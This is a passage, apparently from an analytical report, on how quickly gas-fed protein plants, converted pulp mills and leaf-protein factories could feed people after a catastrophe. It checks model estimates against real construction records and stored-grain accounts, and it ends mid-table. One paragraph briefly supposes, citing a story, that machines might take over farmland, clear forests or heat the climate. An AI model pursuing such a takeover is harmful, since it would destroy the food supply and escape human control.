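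The emergency figures are much less certain than the ordinary ones. Richards writes that he has no strong justification for his assumptions and calls the halved delivery times "basically a placeholder". He took the faster construction from ALLFED, so his emergency schedule doesn't independently confirm that part of the 2022 estimate. He also assumes no advance preparation, such as finished designs or chosen sites, which could save more time.

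The 2022 study's allowance of 4 weeks before construction is harder to defend. It is based on companies that switched to making other goods, often in factories they already had. Richards describes a Ford car parts plant that began making ventilators within a month and had made 50,000 after five months. Ford already had a building, a workforce and power, whereas a protein plant on an empty site would need a design before anyone could order its tanks. The Synonym schedule is therefore the better guide to when production would start, although an emergency programme with designs ready might be faster.

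If new plants took 22 to 29 months to build, the share of protein supplied after one year would fall from 7–11% to zero. The date of full supply would change less, because money is the main limit on it in the 2022 calculation. At $481 million each, paying for enough plants to cover the world's protein would take 2.4–3.8 years, however quickly each one was built. At Synonym's price, it would take 3.6–5.7 years, even without the extra cost of night work. Some of the price difference is inflation, since the 2022 study uses 2020 dollars. But Synonym's figure probably deserves more weight, because it draws on suppliers' prices, whereas Unibio was projecting the cost of its own product. Richards says Synonym's approach has come within about 30% of the actual cost on projects that were later built.

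### Hundreds of plants at once

The Synonym schedule is for one plant ordered in a normal market. Feeding the United States entirely on this powder would take 64 million tonnes a year, or about 73 million allowing for waste. That would require about 730 plants, each making 100,000 tonnes a year and feeding about 460,000 people. Richards counts 704 because his model plant makes slightly more than 100,000 tonnes. The plants would cost about $530 billion, or 1.9% of US GDP.

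At the same rate, the world would need about 18,000 plants. To open them all within two years, builders would have to complete 25 a day. The hydrogen study estimates 12,600 plants of the same size, mainly because it uses an energy content of 22 megajoules per kilogram of powder, or about 5,260 kcal, while Richards uses 3,982 kcal. His figure fits the powder's composition better. The protein and fat would supply about 3,700 kcal per kilogram, so the remaining fifth of the powder would need twice as much energy per kilogram as sugar to bring the total to 5,260. The choice of energy figure affects the calorie estimates but not the protein estimates.

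Most of the bulk inputs for the US plants are obtainable. According to Richards, the plants would use about 16% of the country's natural gas and 6% of its electricity, and building them would take 53% of a year's stainless steel. Nitrogen would be harder to supply. All the nitrogen in US fertiliser would meet only about 93% of the need, though bacteria with less protein would require less.

Specialised equipment is the weakest point. The plants would need $30 billion of spray dryers, about 16 times what US makers sell in a year, and $20 billion of industrial chillers, more than 60 times annual sales. Richards thinks US manufacturers may be unable to make this much in the time available, even if they dropped non-essential work. Annual sales are a crude measure of what an industry could produce in an emergency, and after 1940 US carmakers filled a $9.2 billion order for warplanes within a year.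 But ordering this much equipment would be more likely to lengthen the quoted delivery times than to halve them. Data centres also use large chillers, so a rapidly growing AI industry would compete for the equipment in shortest supply.

Existing factories might help with drying. García Martínez and colleagues found that the world's cheese powder and fertiliser factories together handle more tonnes a year than the protein plants would. Reusing their dryers, buildings and steam supplies could save about 40% of the capital cost, though the researchers doubt that much of the specialised equipment would suit the new process.

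The task becomes much smaller if the plants supply only protein. At 60 grams a day, the US would need about 12 million tonnes of powder, from roughly 120 plants. Even then, orders would equal almost three years' worth of sales for spray dryers and about eleven for chillers. Stopping at protein also makes nutritional sense, because someone living on the powder alone would eat more than 380 grams of protein a day, about twice the tolerable amount Richards gives for a person of the average weight he assumes. They would also get no vitamin C and about five times the recommended upper limit of copper. García Martínez and colleagues likewise recommend building no more plants than are needed to supply protein.

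Plants that already exist when harvests fail would avoid the delay. García Martínez and colleagues estimate that each could cover the protein needs of up to 2.6 million people, and one built for animal feed would need only an extra step to remove nucleic acids before it could make food for people. Building even a few in advance would also speed up later ones. In Richards's emergency schedule, experience from an earlier plant saves more than 6 months, which in his worst case is roughly the difference between opening before and after US food stores run out.

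## Conversion studies: sugar from plant fibre and protein from leaves

Converting an existing factory avoids some of the delays of building a new one. In *Rapid repurposing of pulp and paper mills, biorefineries, and breweries*, Throup, García Martínez and colleagues (2021) estimated how soon such factories could make edible sugar from wood and straw. They expect converted pulp and paper mills to start producing sugar about 5 months after a catastrophe, at a rate that would match the world's current sugar consumption, which provides 11% of its calories. After about 9 months, sugar could supply 28% of the calories people need.

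The dates depend on the same formulas as the protein estimates. The amounts are probably too high, because Throup and colleagues appear to have counted about five times as much pulping capacity as the world has.

### How wood becomes sugar

Dry wood or straw is typically 40–50% cellulose, 25–30% hemicellulose and 15–20% lignin. Cellulose consists of long chains of glucose packed into stiff fibres. Hemicellulose has shorter chains of several sugars, and lignin is the hard material that binds the fibres together.

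Throup and colleagues used a model ethanol plant that the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) designed, but stopped the process before fermentation. Heat and dilute sulphuric acid turn the hemicellulose into dissolved sugars and open up the fibres. After ammonia neutralises the acid, enzymes called cellulases cut the exposed cellulose into glucose in large tanks. Filters remove the lignin, evaporators thicken the syrup, and a boiler burns the lignin to make steam and electricity.

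Other methods break down cellulose without enzymes. Wood-sugar factories used strong acid in the last century, and the company Renmatix uses water at very high temperature and pressure.

Besides glucose, the syrup contains xylose, which people digest only partly, and arabinose, which they cannot digest. Throup and colleagues therefore count it as 3.3 kcal per gram instead of the usual 4. Pretreatment can also produce furfural, a toxic chemical that the factory would have to remove.

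Very few companies have made this sugar for people to eat. Of the 21 companies and institutions working on sugar from plant fibre that replied to the US Department of Energy in 2016, only one described its product as edible. Since then, Renmatix and Comet Bio have developed edible versions. According to an opinion piece from the World Economic Forum (2026), nearly all the companies that tried to sell glucose from waste failed because they could not compete with cheap, subsidised corn sugar. In a famine, that competition would disappear, but few experienced operators would be available to run the new factories.

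### What a pulp mill has and what it lacks

Pulp mills already use chemicals and heat to separate cellulose from wood, which is close to the pretreatment needed to make sugar. NARA's *Wood to alcohol conversion technology suitable for a pulp mill retrofit* (2015) notes that they also tend to be near forests and have transport links, storage and permits. It estimates that a new plant for turning wood waste into products such as jet fuel would cost more than $850 million.

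Throup and colleagues compared four kinds of factory with NREL's model, item by item. They estimate that a pulp and paper mill has 85% of the necessary equipment, measured by cost. For a mill of roughly the model's size, the missing equipment would cost $46 million, compared with $298 million for a full set of equipment. The table gives their results for factories of average size with round-the-clock construction.

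| Factory | Equipment already there | Total cost ($ million) | Construction (weeks) | Sugar a year (million tonnes) | Retail price per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New plant | 0% | 821 | 28 | 0.33 | $1.74 |
| Pulp and paper mill | 85% | 57 | 19 | 0.11 | $0.82 |
| Sugarcane ethanol plant | 61% | 405 | 25 | 0.56 | $0.92 |
| Corn ethanol plant | 62% | 780 | 28 | 0.62 | $1.16 |
| Brewery | 38% | 108 | 21 | 0.04 | $1.26 |

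For the same yearly output, converting a pulp mill costs about a fifth as much as building a new plant. That matters more than the 9 weeks it saves in construction, because a limited budget would pay for about five times as much capacity. The saving may be smaller in practice, because Throup and colleagues assume no extra spending on the mill's pulping equipment but say it probably could not do the new job without upgrades. Their comparison is for mills that use the kraft process, a common chemical method, and they expect other mills to get less sugar from the same wood.

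The main thing a pulp mill lacks for making sugar is enzymes. It would need tanks where the enzymes can work on the cellulose, and a unit for producing them. In the model plant, this unit has its own series of fermenters, in which operators build up a culture from a small seed batch. The mill cannot turn cellulose into sugar until the unit works or somebody else supplies enzymes.

Throup and colleagues think that a brewery's yeast equipment could probably produce all the enzymes needed to make sugar from plant fibre, but a brewery has no pretreatment equipment or suitable boiler. It might therefore be quicker for breweries to make enzymes for nearby mills than to become sugar plants themselves. Converting breweries would also be the most expensive option per kilogram of sugar.

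### Where the five months come from

The estimate allows 4 weeks for design and organisation and 19 weeks for round-the-clock construction, so first output comes in week 23. As in the methane study, each mill then runs at half capacity for a quarter of its ordinary construction time of 58 weeks, or about 15 weeks. It would reach full output around week 38, or just under 9 months.

The 19 weeks are 32% of 58. The protein estimates took this 32% from Throup and colleagues, who based the loss of output per hour on a study of construction sites that worked around the clock on weekdays only. They also considered doubling the number of workers, but the work would still take 87% of the original time because crews get in each other's way. With overtime, output per hour would fall to 42% of normal by the tenth week of 84-hour weeks. Building modules elsewhere could finish a plant 20–50% sooner, but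 other factories would have to expand first to make them.

The 58-week figure comes from a formula that estimates time from cost, like the one in the methane study, fitted to past UK factories. After Throup and colleagues removed some outliers, cost explained about half of the variation in time. The formula is for new buildings, and they acknowledge that it may suit conversions less well. It also leaves out delivery times. A conversion needs less equipment, but engineers would have to fit it into working mills whose layouts differ.

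The date of first output is most sensitive to planning time. NREL expects design and organisation to take 12 months, but Throup and colleagues assume 4 weeks, as in the methane study. If planning took the full year, first output would come in about month 16. If planning took 4 weeks but construction went at the ordinary pace, first output would come in about month 14. Designs prepared in advance would shorten planning, and Throup and colleagues recommend openly available engineering plans and a list of approved sites.

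### How much sugar the factories could make

Together, the pulp and paper mills in the study could make enough sugar to meet roughly 28% of world need. About 4,300 mills producing 110,000 tonnes each would make some 470 million tonnes a year, compared with a world need equivalent to 1.7 billion tonnes of carbohydrate.

Throup and colleagues estimated the number of mills in the world by scaling up the number in Europe, and assumed each one produces the European average of 234,300 tonnes of pulp a year. This implies about 1 billion tonnes of pulp, but the world makes only around 200 million, probably because many of the mills they counted make paper from recycled or purchased pulp and so have no equipment for breaking down wood.

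If sugar output is proportional to pulp output, as in the study, 200 million tonnes of capacity would supply only 5–6% of the world's calories. In the first months, at half capacity, the supply would be less than 3%, or about a quarter of present sugar consumption.

The ethanol plants do not have this problem, because their assumed number and size fit the world's real ethanol output. At full capacity, they would add about 13% of calories. Converting them and the pulp mills would take a little over half of the $489 billion annual budget that the protein estimates also use. This would bring the total to about 18% of calories soon after the end of the first year, if construction went as quickly as the study assumes. By this rough correction, sugar would be a useful supplement but would not get people through the famine, as the 28% figure suggests it could.

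In 2014, Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce, who both worked on the 2021 study, calculated that sugar from plant fibre could meet all of the world's calorie needs after a year. The 2021 paper, whose estimate is much lower, calls that result optimistic.

The supply of plant fibre also depends partly on farming. Throup and colleagues calculate that replacing all of the world's calories with sugar would take 4.7 billion tonnes of dry plant matter a year. They estimate that crop residues such as straw could cover 74% of this and the current wood harvest 21%. But if harvests fell by 90%, most of the straw would disappear too.

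Wood is therefore the safer supply, and it may be more plentiful than they estimate. They assume 250 kilograms of dry matter per cubic metre of log, but most timber contains 400–500. Pulp mills already receive the wood they would need, while most ethanol plants are in farming regions and would need wood from elsewhere.

### The US estimate and the limits of sugar

Richards also estimated how much sugar the United States could make by converting its ethanol plants, breweries, and pulp and paper mills. Over a year, they could make about 33 million tonnes of digestible sugar, or about 52% of the country's calories. This would use about 40% of the country's yearly wood harvest. The calorie share is probably so high because the United States has most of the world's corn ethanol plants.

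Richards counts this as only 91 days of food for each year of production, instead of the 190 days that 52% would provide, because the US might be unable to convert every site. He also assumes that production starts 6 months after the disaster. He treats the sugar as a stopgap that gives builders more time to finish protein factories. Although mushrooms grown on wood are more nutritious, he prefers sugar because mushrooms would need 15–25 times as much wood for the same calories and take longer to scale up.

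A 91-day supply is a quarter of a year's calories, the most that the US Institute of Medicine recommends getting from added sugar. For someone eating 2,100 kcal a day, that is 525 kcal a day, or about 160 grams of the mixed syrup by dry weight. The undigested xylose and arabinose would reach the gut bacteria and could cause diarrhoea, so some people might tolerate less of the syrup than of table sugar.

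Sugar provides no protein, fat, vitamins or minerals. Starving people could get more than 25% of their calories from it for a while, but only if other foods supplied those nutrients. Throup and colleagues suggest feeding some of the sugar to fungi that produce protein, or to microbes that make vitamins. This would get around the dietary limit, but it would require more fermentation plants and lose some of the calories.

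### Pressing protein from leaves

Leaves could supply some of the protein that sugar lacks, and people could extract it at home. In *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, Pearce, Khaksari and Denkenberger (2019) made protein concentrate from red maple leaves with equipment that most households could obtain. They blended the leaves, wrapped them in cheesecloth and put them in rapidly boiling water for five minutes, then pressed the cloth, sieved out the fragments and skimmed off the concentrate.

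A factory presses green juice out of the leaves, leaving a fibrous pulp. It heats the juice to about 85°C so that the protein clots, then uses a centrifuge to separate the clots from the brown liquid. Cattle can eat the pulp, or the factory can break it down into sugar. In the traditional method, much of the toxic material stays in the brown liquid, so workers throw the liquid away or find another use for it.

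Both methods need a lot of leaves. According to Pearce and colleagues, the concentrate contains about 8% of the leaves' original dry matter, and simple equipment recovers less. *Green Biomass-Based Protein for Sustainable Feed and Food Supply* reports that concentrate from alfalfa, a common fodder plant, is about 40% protein. At those rates, 50 grams of protein would take about 1.6 kilograms of dry leaves, or 6–8 kilograms of fresh ones. A family of four would have to gather and process 25–30 kilograms of fresh leaves every day, so home production makes more sense as a supplement than as the main source of protein.

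Factories can recover more protein from leaves by pressing the pulp again. *Increasing protein recovery from lucerne by a second pressing* (2026) describes a demonstration that did this with alfalfa pulp and dilute sodium hydroxide. Protein from the second pressing cost more than protein from fresh leaves. Further pressings cost as much as the second but recovered less, so the study recommends one extra pressing at most. If leaves were the scarce input, the extra cost could be worth paying.

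### How fast leaf factories could expand

Martínez, Behr and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Global potential of integrated biorefineries for leaf protein and sugar* that factories making only leaf protein could meet the world's protein needs within 2 years. Factories making both leaf protein and sugar could supply about 5% of the world's calories in one year. The lead author is the García Martínez of the methane study.

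*Green leaves, global scale* (Milne and García Martínez, 2026) bases these results on construction times of 86–90 weeks for a factory of the reference size at an ordinary pace, and 28–29 weeks with round-the-clock construction. Ross Milne runs Leaft Foods, which sells leaf protein, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. The shorter time is again 32% of the longer one, so this estimate has the same weakness as those for sugar and methane protein. Leaf factories might come closer to the formula than gas fermentation plants, because pressing leaves does not involve explosive gases.

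If the combined factories made equal weights of protein concentrate and sugar, supplying 5% of people's calories would provide only about a tenth of the protein they need. The factories' slow start is consistent with the sugar results, since a new plant that breaks down fibre costs far more than a converted one. Milne and García Martínez say that using old pulp mills could significantly reduce the cost of the factories' sugar section.

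Expanding the crop could take longer than opening the factories. Martínez and colleagues find that grasslands could grow enough alfalfa and clover to meet the world's protein needs even in an extreme nuclear winter, but only if farmers produced several times as much of these plants as they do now. Farmers would have to obtain seed, sow it across land that now grows other grasses, and wait for the plants to establish themselves while the weather worsened. The 2-year figure is for opening factories, and there seems to be no solid estimate of how long the planting would take.

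There seems to be no solid estimate for household production either. Its ramp-up time would depend on how quickly people learned the method, which leaves they could safely use and how long those leaves lasted. Pearce and colleagues suggest that leaves could fill the gap between about 6 months, when food reserves run out, and about 1 year, when other resilient foods reach full production. They do not estimate how many people leaves could feed during those months.

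### Which leaves are safe to eat

Trees could supply leaves without any planting, but researchers have tested few species. Pearce and colleagues screened leaf concentrate from red maple, the most common tree in the United States. They separated it into its chemical components, measured the mass of each, and compared the results with databases of known compounds and toxic substances.

They detected thousands of compounds and identified eight as toxic with high confidence. Most of the eight are harmless in normal amounts, including citric acid, which is common in citrus fruit, and three amino acids that occur in ordinary protein. Coumarin is the main concern because it can damage the liver. The United States banned it as a food additive in 1954, and the European Union limits it in food. The researchers did not measure how much coumarin the concentrate contained.

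They conclude that the eight compounds pose no substantial risk "unless consumed in abundance". But a person relying on leaves for protein would have to eat a lot of concentrate, about 125 grams a day. In their later sugar study, Throup, Pearce, Denkenberger and colleagues wrote only that people could eat leaf concentrate in small quantities for its vitamins and minerals.

The test could also have missed toxins. Water extracts some compounds poorly, the databases are incomplete, and some toxins may never have been studied. Two analyses of the same data also differed widely, with one confidently identifying 20 compounds and the other only 2. Red maple leaves can poison horses, so a method that mainly finds familiar food compounds may have missed something important.

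A faster approach would be to compare each new leaf with a related one that people already eat. Pearce and colleagues suggest comparing red maple with yellow maple, whose leaves people in Japan eat fried in batter. *Global Distribution of Forest Classes and Leaf Biomass* (Fist, Adesanya and colleagues, 2021) estimates that leaf concentrate could feed over 800 million people and identifies which forest types researchers should test first. Researchers could do this testing now at little cost, which would remove a delay that no construction programme could shorten.

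### Plants that are alive or recently dead

Both foods are made from plants, but if the plants died, wood would last much longer than leaves. Richards notes that trees make up about 70% of the mass of land plants and that wood decays more slowly than other plant material. Converted mills could therefore run for some time on dead trees. The world's plants contain about 900 billion tonnes of dry matter, according to Throup and colleagues, so the supply is far larger than any plausible demand for sugar.

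Leaves could be used for a much shorter time than plant fibre. *Production of leaf protein concentrates in green biorefineries as alternative feed* (2020) describes factories that process freshly harvested leaves. Pearce and colleagues propose using leaves killed by the catastrophe, but not leaves that trees shed naturally, because trees withdraw most of the nutrients before shedding them. Frost after a nuclear war could kill a whole continent's leaves within weeks. By then, few households would know how to process them and no new factory would have opened. After that, leaf protein would have to come from plants that could still grow.

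Production of both foods would suffer less if machines took over farmland gradually. If solar panels replaced crops, as in Critch and Tsimerman's story, mills could still use wood from uncleared land, and leaf factories could use the remaining pasture. But if the machines also cleared the forests, or heated the climate until trees and grass stopped growing, leaf protein production would end with the last leaf harvest, and sugar production would end once the remaining wood had run out or rotted.

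## Records of real construction: how long such plants have taken

The dates given so far for new factories come from formulas and suppliers' quotes. They can be checked against the records of a few similar plants that companies and governments have built since the 1930s. The formulas predict construction time fairly well, but operators have often taken much longer than estimated to reach the planned output.

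### The gas-protein plant in Chongqing

The best test of the methane estimates is a plant in Chongqing, China, that makes FeedKind, a bacterial protein for fish feed. In February 2020, the feed-additive company Adisseo and the US technology company Calysta set up a joint venture, Calysseo, to build it (eFeedLink, 2020). They settled on the site that June. The first phase was due to open by 2022 and produce 20,000 tonnes a year, according to Calysta's *FeedKind® Aquafeed Project with Calysseo settled in Chongqing* (2020). If it ran successfully, the partners would add another 80,000 tonnes, bringing the plant to about the size the emergency estimates assume.

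Work on the site began in early January 2021 (Saving Seafood, 2021). Operators started testing the equipment in June 2022 (Business Wire, *First Industrial-Scale FeedKind® Facility Heralds New Era of Food Security*, June 2022) and switched the plant on that October (Adisseo, *New era of food security beckons*, 2022), about 21 months after work began. The formula in the 2022 methane study gives 87 weeks, or 20 months, for a plant five times as large. Allowing for the difference in size, the formula somewhat underestimated the construction time, but the owners still opened the plant in the year they had planned.

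Then progress slowed. In mid-2023 the plant was still in trial production, and Adisseo expected sales in China to begin by the end of the year (*H1 result estimated landing around CNY 30-35mil*, 2023). They began in April 2024, 18 months after the plant was switched on. Part of the wait was for Chinese regulatory approval, which came that February. But the operators were also still running trials, and Adisseo's *H1 2024* (2024) describes the plant as a demonstration unit whose path to full capacity was "longer than initially planned".

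Calysseo's FeedKind plant never reached full capacity. By the end of October 2025, Calysseo had shut it until it could carry out technical upgrades, according to Adisseo's *Q3 2025* (2025). Adisseo's *Annual report 2025* adds that Calysseo still lacked the money for them. At the end of June 2026 the plant was still idle and Adisseo declined to renew a loan to the venture, according to Protein Production Technology's *Adisseo declines to renew Calysseo shareholder loan as FeedKind plant remains suspended* (2026). Adisseo blamed failed attempts to raise money, a difficult market and unexpected trouble in scaling up production.

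Calysseo appears to have sold little protein in 2025, when its revenue was about $710,000, according to Protein Production Technology. Even at $1,000 a tonne, a low price for fish-feed protein, that would be 710 tonnes, less than 4% of a year's planned output. Output may have been higher if some product went unsold, and the plant did not run for the whole year.

If the first emergency plants in the 2022 methane study had run at 4% of capacity instead of starting at half, they would have supplied less than 1% of the world's protein need after a year, compared with the study's 7–11%. An emergency programme would probably do better than that, because it could pay at once for repairs that Calysseo couldn't afford. But Calysseo had money for most of the first three years, and Calysta had already run a small plant in England, so a shortage of funds probably doesn't fully explain the low output.

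### Older and smaller protein plants

Unibio, whose price projection the methane study uses, has less experience at scale. Its licensee Protelux opened a plant of about 6,000 tonnes a year at Ivangorod in Russia around 2020. The plant priced in the study is 18 times as large. In 2023 Unibio and the Saudi Industrial Investment Group announced plans for a 50,000-tonne plant in Saudi Arabia, about half the size of the study's.

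More than forty years ago, the British company ICI got further. Its plant at Billingham in northern England grew bacteria on methanol, and Richards gives its capacity as up to about 75,000 tonnes a year. ICI approved the project in 1976, after years of pilot work, and began production around 1980. Those four years are close to the 50 months that Synonym's engineers estimate for a first plant. ICI got a single continuous fermenter of about 1,500 cubic metres to work, so growing bacteria on this scale is technically possible. The company closed the plant in the 1980s because soya meal was cheaper.

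The largest programme was in the Soviet Union, where plants grew yeast for animal feed on wax from petroleum. Richards puts some of them at around 100,000 tonnes a year. The first big plants opened in the early 1970s, and by the late 1980s the country was making roughly a million tonnes of microbial protein a year. That is about half a percent of what the world would need to get all its protein this way, after some fifteen years of building by a state that could direct steel, fuel and labour. The Soviet planners weren't trying to avert a famine, so a faster pace may be possible. People living near the plant at Kirishi blamed its protein dust for asthma, and their protests helped to end the programme. Skimping on dust filters to build faster would create the same risk at hundreds of sites.

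Hydrogen-fed protein has a shorter record. The Finnish company Solar Foods began building its first factory, near Helsinki, in late 2021 and opened it in April 2024, about 29 months later and roughly a year behind plan. Its design capacity is 160 tonnes a year, enough protein for about 5,000 people. According to Inderes' *The ramp-up of production at Solar Foods' 01 production facility*, the factory has reached 1 gram of product per litre of tank per hour, the rate it needs for that output. The company's pilot plant, a hundredth of the size, had reached up to 1.6 grams, but the factory still met its target, unlike the Chongqing plant.

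Progress on a second factory has been slower. Engineering work began in February 2025, according to Solar Foods (2025), whose figures imply a capacity of about 12,000 tonnes. In its *Half-year report January–June 2026* (2026), the company still planned to make the decision to build later that year, even though a Finnish state agency had granted €77.8 million in conditional funding. Design, financing and the search for customers have therefore taken 18 months so far, compared with the 4 weeks allowed in the emergency estimates. In a famine, finding customers would not be a problem, and a government could waive the approval the company is waiting for to sell its product as food in the European Union. The remaining engineering work would be harder to skip, because the new factory would be 75 times the size of the old one.

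### Sugar from wood and straw

Several governments turned to wood when war cut off other supplies. Germany built wood-sugar factories in the 1930s and used the sugar mainly to make alcohol and fodder yeast. Switzerland built a plant at Domat/Ems in 1941 and 1942 to make motor fuel from wood. The United States started later, approving a plant at Springfield, Oregon, during the war. Builders finished it only after the war had ended, and it ran briefly.

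After 1940, Swedish pulp mills had lost most of their export customers and sold pulp as fodder for cattle and horses. This was quicker than making sugar from wood because it took no acid, enzymes or new equipment, and so avoided nearly all of the construction. A country doing the same would need to have kept its cows alive, though, and they would pass on only a small part of the calories as milk.

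None of these cases tests Throup and colleagues' estimate that converting a modern pulp mill would take 19 weeks, because they were all new plants or unmodified mills. The nearest modern test is a group of factories that set out to make ethanol from straw and corn stalks. They used almost the same process as the planned sugar factories, but added fermentation and distillation at the end.

| Plant | Construction began | Opened | Months | Planned output (million litres a year) | What followed |
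|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abengoa, Kansas | September 2011 | October 2014 | 37 | 95 | Stopped after about a year; owner insolvent |
| POET-DSM, Iowa | March 2012 | September 2014 | 30 | 76–95 | Commercial production paused in 2019 |
| DuPont, Iowa | November 2012 | October 2015 | 35 | 114 | Sold in 2018; new owner makes gas from the stalks |
| Clariant, Romania | Autumn 2018 | October 2021 | about 37 | 63 | Closed at the end of 2023 |

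The formula that Throup and colleagues use gives about 87 weeks, or 20 months, for a new plant built at an ordinary pace. These four plants took 1.5 to 1.8 times as long, although all were smaller than the model plant. The US Department of Energy picked the Abengoa and POET projects for grants in February 2007, more than seven years before either opened.

Output was more disappointing than construction time. In 2017 the United States made roughly 38 million litres of ethanol from plant fibre, about an eighth of the combined design capacity of the three American plants in the table. Some of that ethanol came from the fibre in corn kernels, at ordinary ethanol plants. Dirt and stones in the bales wore out machinery, and the pretreatment equipment kept clogging. POET-DSM needed about three years after opening to get pretreatment running reliably. Low oil prices then made the ethanol hard to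 sell. Poor fuel sales would not matter in a famine, but clogged equipment would still limit food production.

Pulp mills might avoid some of this trouble. They receive logs and chips, which are cleaner and more uniform than straw, and they already own the machinery to move them. The experience of Raízen, a Brazilian sugar company, fits this explanation. It makes ethanol from sugar cane stalks that reach the plant already washed and milled, and it opened a second, larger plant in 2024, when most of its competitors had given up. Corn ethanol plants would be harder to convert, because their equipment is built for grain and the straw would arrive in bales.

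### Seaweed and leaves

The farmed seaweed harvest grew steadily but slowly from about 10.6 million tonnes (fresh weight) in 2000 to 35 million in 2019, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). That is around 6.5% a year, and growth has been slower since. Indonesia has had the fastest growth of any large producer, from under 4 million tonnes in 2010 to over 11 million in 2015, or about 22% a year. FAO relies on government figures, and Indonesia's may be too high.

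At Indonesia's best rate, a 320-fold expansion of seaweed farming would take 29 years. Jehn and colleagues estimate 9 to 14 months, which would require growth about 24 to 38 times as fast. This gap is weaker evidence against their estimate than it looks, because Indonesian farmers mostly sell to makers of carrageenan, a food thickener, and stop planting when the price falls. Peacetime growth therefore reflects demand for thickener more than the ability to plant seaweed. Still, nobody has organised an expansion close to the simulated one, so there is no record from which to judge how badly it might go.

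Leaf protein has had a small commercial industry for decades. French alfalfa cooperatives, which already ran factories for drying fodder, have sold a protein concentrate for poultry feed since the 1970s, and around 2021 Danish farm companies opened a plant that presses grass and clover. Both sell mainly to feed makers. The European Union approved an alfalfa extract as human food in 2009, but only up to 10 grams a day, less than a tenth of the about 125 grams needed by someone relying on leaves for protein. The limit reflects what had been tested, so regulators would have to go well beyond that evidence to allow such a diet in an emergency.

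### War production and ventilators

Synthetic rubber is probably the most useful wartime precedent, because it needed new chemical plants. In early 1942 Japan cut the United States off from most of its natural rubber. The government paid for about 50 plants, and rival companies built and ran them using a shared recipe. Output of general-purpose synthetic rubber rose from 231 tons in 1941 to about 70,000 tons a month in 1945. The first government plants were producing within months, but only because companies had already done the research and small plants were under way when the crisis came.

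The programme cost about $700 million, roughly 0.4% of a year's national output. Building the 120 or so plants needed to supply the United States with protein alone would cost a similar share, about $90 billion at Synonym's price, or 0.3% of GDP. The rubber programme therefore supports the view that a rich country could build enough protein plants in two to three years if it had designs ready. It is much weaker evidence about building the 700 plants needed to supply all calories, and no evidence about building 18,000 worldwide.

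Aircraft production followed a similar course. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber factory in Michigan in spring 1941, completed its first bombers in autumn 1942, and came close to its target of one an hour only in 1944. First output took about 18 months and full output about three years. This is a better guide than the $9.2 billion warplane order that Richards cites. He says the order was 0.7% of GDP, but GDP was then about $100 billion, which would make it 9%. One of the figures must be wrong, and it is hard to believe that an order that large was delivered within a year, when US factories made about 19,000 military aircraft in 1941 and 96,000 in 1944.

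With money no object, DuPont started building the first full-size plutonium reactor at Hanford, Washington, in October 1943 and had it running 11 months later, in September 1944. That is faster than any of the emergency schedules for a protein plant. But the Hanford site employed about 45,000 construction workers at its peak, and no country could do the same at hundreds of sites at once. The estimates that cut building time to 32% of normal implicitly depend on a similar effort at every site.

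Ventilator production in 2020 is a weak precedent for building resilient food plants. Ford could license an existing design, and its contract for 50,000 ventilators was worth $336 million, less than half of Synonym's estimate for the price of one protein plant. A ventilator is small enough to assemble on a bench and works as soon as it leaves the line, whereas a gas fermentation plant produces nothing until its last part is connected.

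All the American precedents also depended on diverting resources from other uses. In February 1942 the government stopped the production of civilian cars, which freed factories, steel and workers for the war. To build food plants at that pace now, a government would have to be able to divert resources from data centres and chip factories in the same way.

### One plant and hundreds of plants

The table compares observed times with what the estimates give for an ordinary pace, wherever the dates allow it.

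| Case | Observed (months) | Estimated (months) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chongqing, ground-breaking to switch-on | 21 | 20 | 1.05 |
| Chongqing, ground-breaking to full output | more than 57 | 27 | more than 2.1 |
| Chongqing, choice of site to full output | more than 64 | almost 50 | more than 1.3 |
| ICI, approval to first product | about 48 | almost 50, to full output | about 1 |
| Straw ethanol, ground-breaking to opening | 30–37 | 20 | 1.5–1.8 |

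The Chongqing figures for full output stop at October 2025, when Calysseo announced the shutdown, so the true ratios are higher and may have no upper limit. The ratios are only a rough guide because they come from so few plants. They also leave out projects that never opened, such as the plant in Memphis, Tennessee, that Calysta and the grain trader Cargill broke ground on in 2017. It was meant to make up to 200,000 tonnes a year but never produced anything.

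None of these firms was building in response to a famine. Adisseo could wait for financing, Solar Foods can wait for customers, and ICI could close a working plant because soya was cheap. A government facing mass starvation would do none of these things, so commercial dates overstate how long the same work would take in an emergency. We can't tell by how much, because the companies don't publish how much of each delay came from money and how much from engineering.

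On the other hand, firms build one plant at a time, choose where to build it, and use the most experienced people they can find. Calysseo planned to add its 80,000 tonnes only after the first 20,000 had worked. An emergency programme would have to order hundreds of plants before the first had run, so a design fault like the one that seems to have held back Chongqing would appear in all of them at once. Far more engineers would be working on the fix, and they could compare results from many sites, but they would have to carry it out at every site with replacement parts from the same few suppliers.

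Wartime shipbuilding is the usual example of how repetition speeds up construction. The first American Liberty ships, which were standard cargo ships, took around 230 days each to build, and by 1943 the average was about 42. Shipyards got faster because they launched the ships one after another, and each crew could learn from the previous hull. If food stores would last two years and a protein plant takes at least that long to build, nobody would finish a first plant in time to learn from it. The experience would have to come from plants already running, but the Chongqing plant, the largest built so far to feed bacteria on methane, was idle at last report.

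## Stock accounts: how long stored food would last

If new protein plants take about two years to build, people would have to live on stored food in the meantime, plus whatever converted mills and seaweed farms could add. The United States could probably do this for nearly two years, even starting in the month when its stocks are lowest, but most other countries could do it for only a few months.

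### From tonnes of grain to months of eating

Agricultural agencies usually report grain stocks as a share of a normal year's use. That measure is a poor guide to how long the grain could feed people in a famine, because much of the world's grain normally goes to animals and fuel. Researchers instead count the calories in a stock, assume all of it goes to people, subtract waste and spoilage, and divide by the population's daily ration.

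American maize shows how much this changes the answer. *WASDE* (2026), the US Department of Agriculture (USDA)'s monthly forecast of farm supplies, projects that the country will have about 1.945 billion bushels (49 million tonnes) left at the end of August 2026, just before the new harvest. At the normal rate of use, that would last 43 days. But USDA expects 37% of the maize used over the following year to go to animal feed, 34% to ethanol and 20% to exports. If Americans kept the stored maize and ate it themselves, it would feed 340 million people for about 250 days at 2,100 kcal a day.

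American consumers now waste about 33% of their food, and Richards assumes that good management would cut this to 13%. The maize would then last about 220 days, compared with 170 if waste stayed at 33%.

A government would have to divert the maize quickly. At the normal rate, American animals eat maize containing 2.2 times the calories the whole population would need under rationing, and ethanol plants use maize containing about twice the calories the population would need. Each month of delay would use up more than four months of rationed food.

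### The American account

Richards counts the food that the United States would have if every crop died in September, when its stores are lowest.

| Source | Days of food, no losses | Days of food, after waste and spoilage |
|---|---|---|
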